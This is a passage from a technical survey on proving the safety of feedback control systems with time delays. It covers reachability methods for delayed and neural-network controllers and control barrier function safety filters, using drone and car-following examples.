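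In *Over- and Under-Approximating Reach Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2018) assume that an equation without delay governs the first τ seconds, which keeps the set of histories manageable. A starting state and a disturbance then determine the whole history. They over-approximate the set of states that the loop can reach under some disturbance, and under-approximate the set of states that, whatever the disturbance, it can reach from some starting state. If the under-approximation overlaps the forbidden region, then for any disturbance some starting state leads to a violation.

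They also save computation by following only the boundary of the starting set. This works if two different starting states never lead to the same state at the same time, because the boundary then always maps to the boundary. To guarantee this, they limit the delay. Let M and N be bounds on how strongly the rate of change depends on the present and the delayed state. For some numbers R and ε, both greater than 1, the delay must not exceed

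(ε − 1)/(εR(M + Nε)) or (R − 1)/(R(M + Nε)),

and two similar limits apply to the starting phase.

For the drone starting from a hover, M = 0 and N = k, and the starting phase adds no limit. The best choice of R and ε gives kτ ≤ 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, so with k = 5 the delay can be at most 0.034 s. Some such limit is unavoidable because when kτ exceeds 1/e, every drone that starts from a hover overshoots. Their motions are multiples of each other, so they all cross the mark at the same moment, when the whole starting set has shrunk to a point. The method of steps still works at longer delays, but following the boundary is no longer enough.

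### Proofs for unlimited time

Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed period. Xue and colleagues note that some over-approximation methods for delayed equations also cover infinite time. A simple way to extend a finite calculation is to continue it until a stability certificate can cover all later times.

For x₀ = 1.1 m, the method of steps rules out a collision during the first 0.75 s (three delay intervals), and the functional found earlier rules one out after that. The functional starts at 0.4x₀² for a hovering drone, which guarantees only that the drone stays within 1.41x₀ of the mark. This is 1.56 m, which is beyond the wall. By 0.75 s, the functional has fallen to about 0.136x₀², so from then on the drone stays within 0.83x₀, which is less than 0.92 m and short of the wall.

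For a small neural controller, the condition of Mo and colleagues already gives a bound that holds for all time. The neural drone certified with it earlier stays within 1 m of the mark at every update. It flies in a straight line at constant speed between updates, so it also stays within 1 m then and never hits a wall more than 1 m from the mark.

### Neural controllers with a held command

Tools for larger networks usually assume that the controller measures the state at regular intervals and holds each command until the next measurement. For each interval, Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, first bound the network's output by linear functions of the state. They then add the command to the state as an extra, constant variable and propagate the enlarged set to the next measurement. *Open- and Closed-Loop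 Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) uses the same method, combining the set of states with the set of possible commands in every control cycle.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead treats all the time steps as one long computation and bounds it as a whole. This keeps track of how later states depend on earlier ones, which the range-only calculation for the drone did not. If the bounds are too loose, the paper's tool, CLIPPER, splits the range of a state at some step, or of a neuron's input, and bounds each part separately. In two benchmarks, splitting intermediate states as well as starting states made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only starting states, with the same number of parts.

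CLIPPER proved the required property for a cruise control with six states over 50 steps in 0.5 s, while four other tools took between 10 and 111 s. It proved the required property in six of the eight benchmarks where that property holds. None of the six tools compared could handle a quadrotor with 12 states. The proofs are for discrete-time models, so they don't cover the motion between steps.

Shen and Chou bounded the motion of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 states in total, over 2 s using 0.20 s of computing time. Longer periods are harder to bound. When they extended the period fivefold for a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the set bounding its motion became infinitely large in 42% of runs. Splitting the starting set reduced this to 24%.

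Both system definitions include the sawtooth delay that comes from holding a command, but no other delay, such as the time a camera or a network needs. To add a delay of ten steps, Shen and Chou's method would have to append to the state all the commands that have not yet taken effect. For the machine with six states and two inputs, the enlarged state would grow from 8 entries to 26. Memory use grows with the square of this number, so it would rise about elevenfold. A grid would grow far faster, but if loose bounds force the tool to split ranges, the number of parts can again grow exponentially.

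CLIPPER's long computation already contains the earlier states, so a constant delay of d steps would only require feeding the network the state from d steps earlier and specifying a set of starting histories for the first d steps. If the delay can vary, each step would have to allow for several possible old states, which makes the bounds looser.

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, treat the whole loop as a black box. They search the starting states for the most extreme outcome, using a limit on how much a change in the starting state can change the result. If every flight starts from a hover, the same search would need no extra dimensions for the delay. But a guaranteed limit can be very loose. Even without delay, for a drone with a network of slope 5 and updates every 0.05 s, their formula allows differences to grow by 25% per step, or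 about 87-fold in one second, when in reality they shrink. The tool therefore estimates smaller local limits, and its result is only as reliable as those estimates.

Few results cover both delay and a neural network. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) report that a neural system for avoiding aircraft collisions remains safe with human delay. Their method divides the state space into cells, uses a verifier to list the actions the network could output in each cell, and then finds all the cells those actions could lead to.

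The other example, which has no delay, gives an idea of the size of the computation. A car with two state variables and three possible actions has to gain momentum between two hills. Bounding the network took 341,523 cells and 73 s, and proving that the car always reaches its goal then took a few seconds. Having few actions also keeps the number of cells needed to store a delay relatively small. Two pending actions would multiply the number of cells by nine, to about 3 million, while storing one old measurement at the same resolution could take over 100 billion combinations.

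Reachability analysis can also run backward, from a region to the states that lead into it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis for neural controllers. With delay, the backward search would have to find histories of states instead of single states.

### Barrier functions

One can also leave the network unverified and correct its commands when they become dangerous. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the permitted region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The region stays safe if every command satisfies

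dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive rate α. The condition allows h to fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. In discrete time, the corresponding condition is h(x(k+1)) ≥ γh(x(k)) with γ between 0 and 1. As *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows, applying it repeatedly gives h(x(k)) ≥ γᵏh(x(0)), which can't be negative if h starts positive.

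A safety filter replaces the main controller's command with the closest one that satisfies the condition. For a drone approaching a wall, h is the distance to the wall, and the filter limits the approach speed to αh. The main controller can be any neural network, because the proof uses only the filtered command. If the filter has its own fast sensor, the network's computing time doesn't count towards the filter's delay.

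### Delay in the state

How a filter should handle delay depends on where the delay occurs. With a state delay, the machine's motion depends on its past, but commands act immediately. *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) treats this case by replacing h with a functional H of the whole history. The safe set then contains histories, and the filter has to keep dH/dt ≥ −αH.

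The present command must be able to influence the functional H. If H depends only on the state τ seconds ago, no command can change it. If H depends on the average over the last τ seconds, the command doesn't immediately affect dH/dt, but it does affect how dH/dt changes. Kiss and colleagues then apply the same kind of condition to dH/dt + αH. In one simulation this kept the root-mean-square of the state over the last second below 1, although the state itself sometimes exceeded 1.

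Their simplest example is

x'(t) = x(t)³ + x(t−1)u(t),

with the requirement that x stay between −1 and 1. Without control, a state that has been constant at 0.4 passes 1 after 2.6 s and grows to infinity after 3.1 s. With H = 1 − x² and α = 1, the filter has to ensure that

2x(t)(x(t)³ + x(t−1)u(t)) ≤ 1 − x(t)².

With u = 0, this holds until x reaches 0.707, after about 2.1 s. From then on, the filter applies just enough control to make both sides equal, so 1 − x² halves about every 0.7 s but never reaches zero.

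The delay matters here because how strongly a command acts depends on the delayed state, x(t−1). When x(t) reaches 0.9, x(t−1) is about 0.70, and the filter must command u = −0.90. A filter that used 0.9 for both states would command only −0.69. The state would then grow at 0.25 per second, while the condition allows only 0.11.

But the example doesn't satisfy the paper's definition, which requires a suitable command for every history. If x was zero one second ago and is now 0.9, no command has any effect, and the state grows at 0.73 per second. The simulation never produces such a history because it starts at 0.4 and stays positive. The guarantee therefore needs a set of histories that excludes these cases.

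### Delay in the command

With an input delay, the command takes effect τ seconds late, as in the braking example. Suppose a filter for the drone ignores this and limits the approach speed to α times a distance that is τ seconds old. If the main controller always flies towards the wall as fast as the filter permits, the distance obeys

h'(t) = −αh(t−τ).

This is the drone's original loop with α in place of k. If ατ exceeds 1/e, the distance overshoots zero and the drone hits the wall. At a delay of 0.25 s, α can be at most 1.47 per second, so a drone hovering 1 m from the wall may approach it at no more than 1.47 m/s.

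A faster filter has to use the state predicted for the moment the command takes effect, calculated as in predictor feedback. With an exact prediction, the filter can use any α. If the predicted distance may be wrong by up to e, the filter subtracts e from it before applying the condition. For a drone that flies at up to 5 m/s with a delay known to within 0.05 s, e is 0.25 m, so the drone stops that far short of the wall.

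*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves safety when predictions are exact and gives a modified condition for when their errors are bounded. It also notes that longer delays usually mean larger errors.

Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, add limits on the command itself. Their filter adjusts the command's rate of change, so it can treat a limit on braking force as a second barrier. The two barriers can conflict if keeping a safe distance requires harder braking than the car can manage. They derive an exact condition for when a command can satisfy both barriers, and this condition has to be checked for each design.

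In one simulation, a car at 20 m/s follows another at 14 m/s from 105 m behind. Its acceleration and braking commands take effect 1.2 s late and can't exceed 1.96 m/s². The barrier requires a gap of 3 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.8 s at its current speed, plus an allowance for braking to the lead car's speed. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the distance and the braking limits. With an exact prediction, the car stayed within both limits, and its motion matched that of a car without delay.

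Kiss and colleagues then set the filter's assumed delay to only 0.6 s. While the car closes in at 6 m/s, this error alone makes the predicted gap 3.6 m too large. The car broke the distance limit, but it kept both limits when the filter included a margin that grows as the car approaches the edge of the safe set. The theorem guarantees this only if the effect of the prediction error on the controller stays below a threshold set by the margin. They don't calculate that effect for the simulation, so the successful run doesn't show that the theorem applies. If the effect is larger, the theorem guarantees only that the car stays within a larger set.

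All these filters assume that the commands already on their way are safe, since nothing can recall them. If an obstacle appears 5 m ahead of a car that travels 6 m before its brakes respond, no filter can prevent the collision.

### Learned barriers

When no formula for a suitable barrier is known, one can train a neural network to represent it and then verify it. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) does this for groups of agents that must reach a goal without colliding. It combines learned energy functions with learned barriers and writes their conditions in a form that a neural-network verifier can check.

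A learned barrier doesn't have to be retrained for an input delay if the filter applies it to an exact prediction of the state. The predicted state follows the machine's equations without delay, so a barrier verified for those equations remains valid, and the delay adds no dimensions to the verification. The barrier shows that a safe command exists, and the filter can choose that command for the predicted state. By contrast, a stability certificate verified for a fixed controller without delay can fail as soon as the controller acts late.

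If the prediction may be wrong, the filter also needs an upper bound on the slope of the barrier h. When the slope is at most 2 and the prediction error is at most 0.1, h can be wrong by up to 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from h covers this error, but the filter also uses the slope of h and the machine's equations at the predicted state, so it needs margins for those errors too. A network that fits its training data closely can still be steep between the data points, which makes all these margins larger.

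With a state delay, the learned barrier has to take the history as its input, even when prediction is used. For the machine with six states and a delay of ten steps, the verifier would have to search 66 dimensions.
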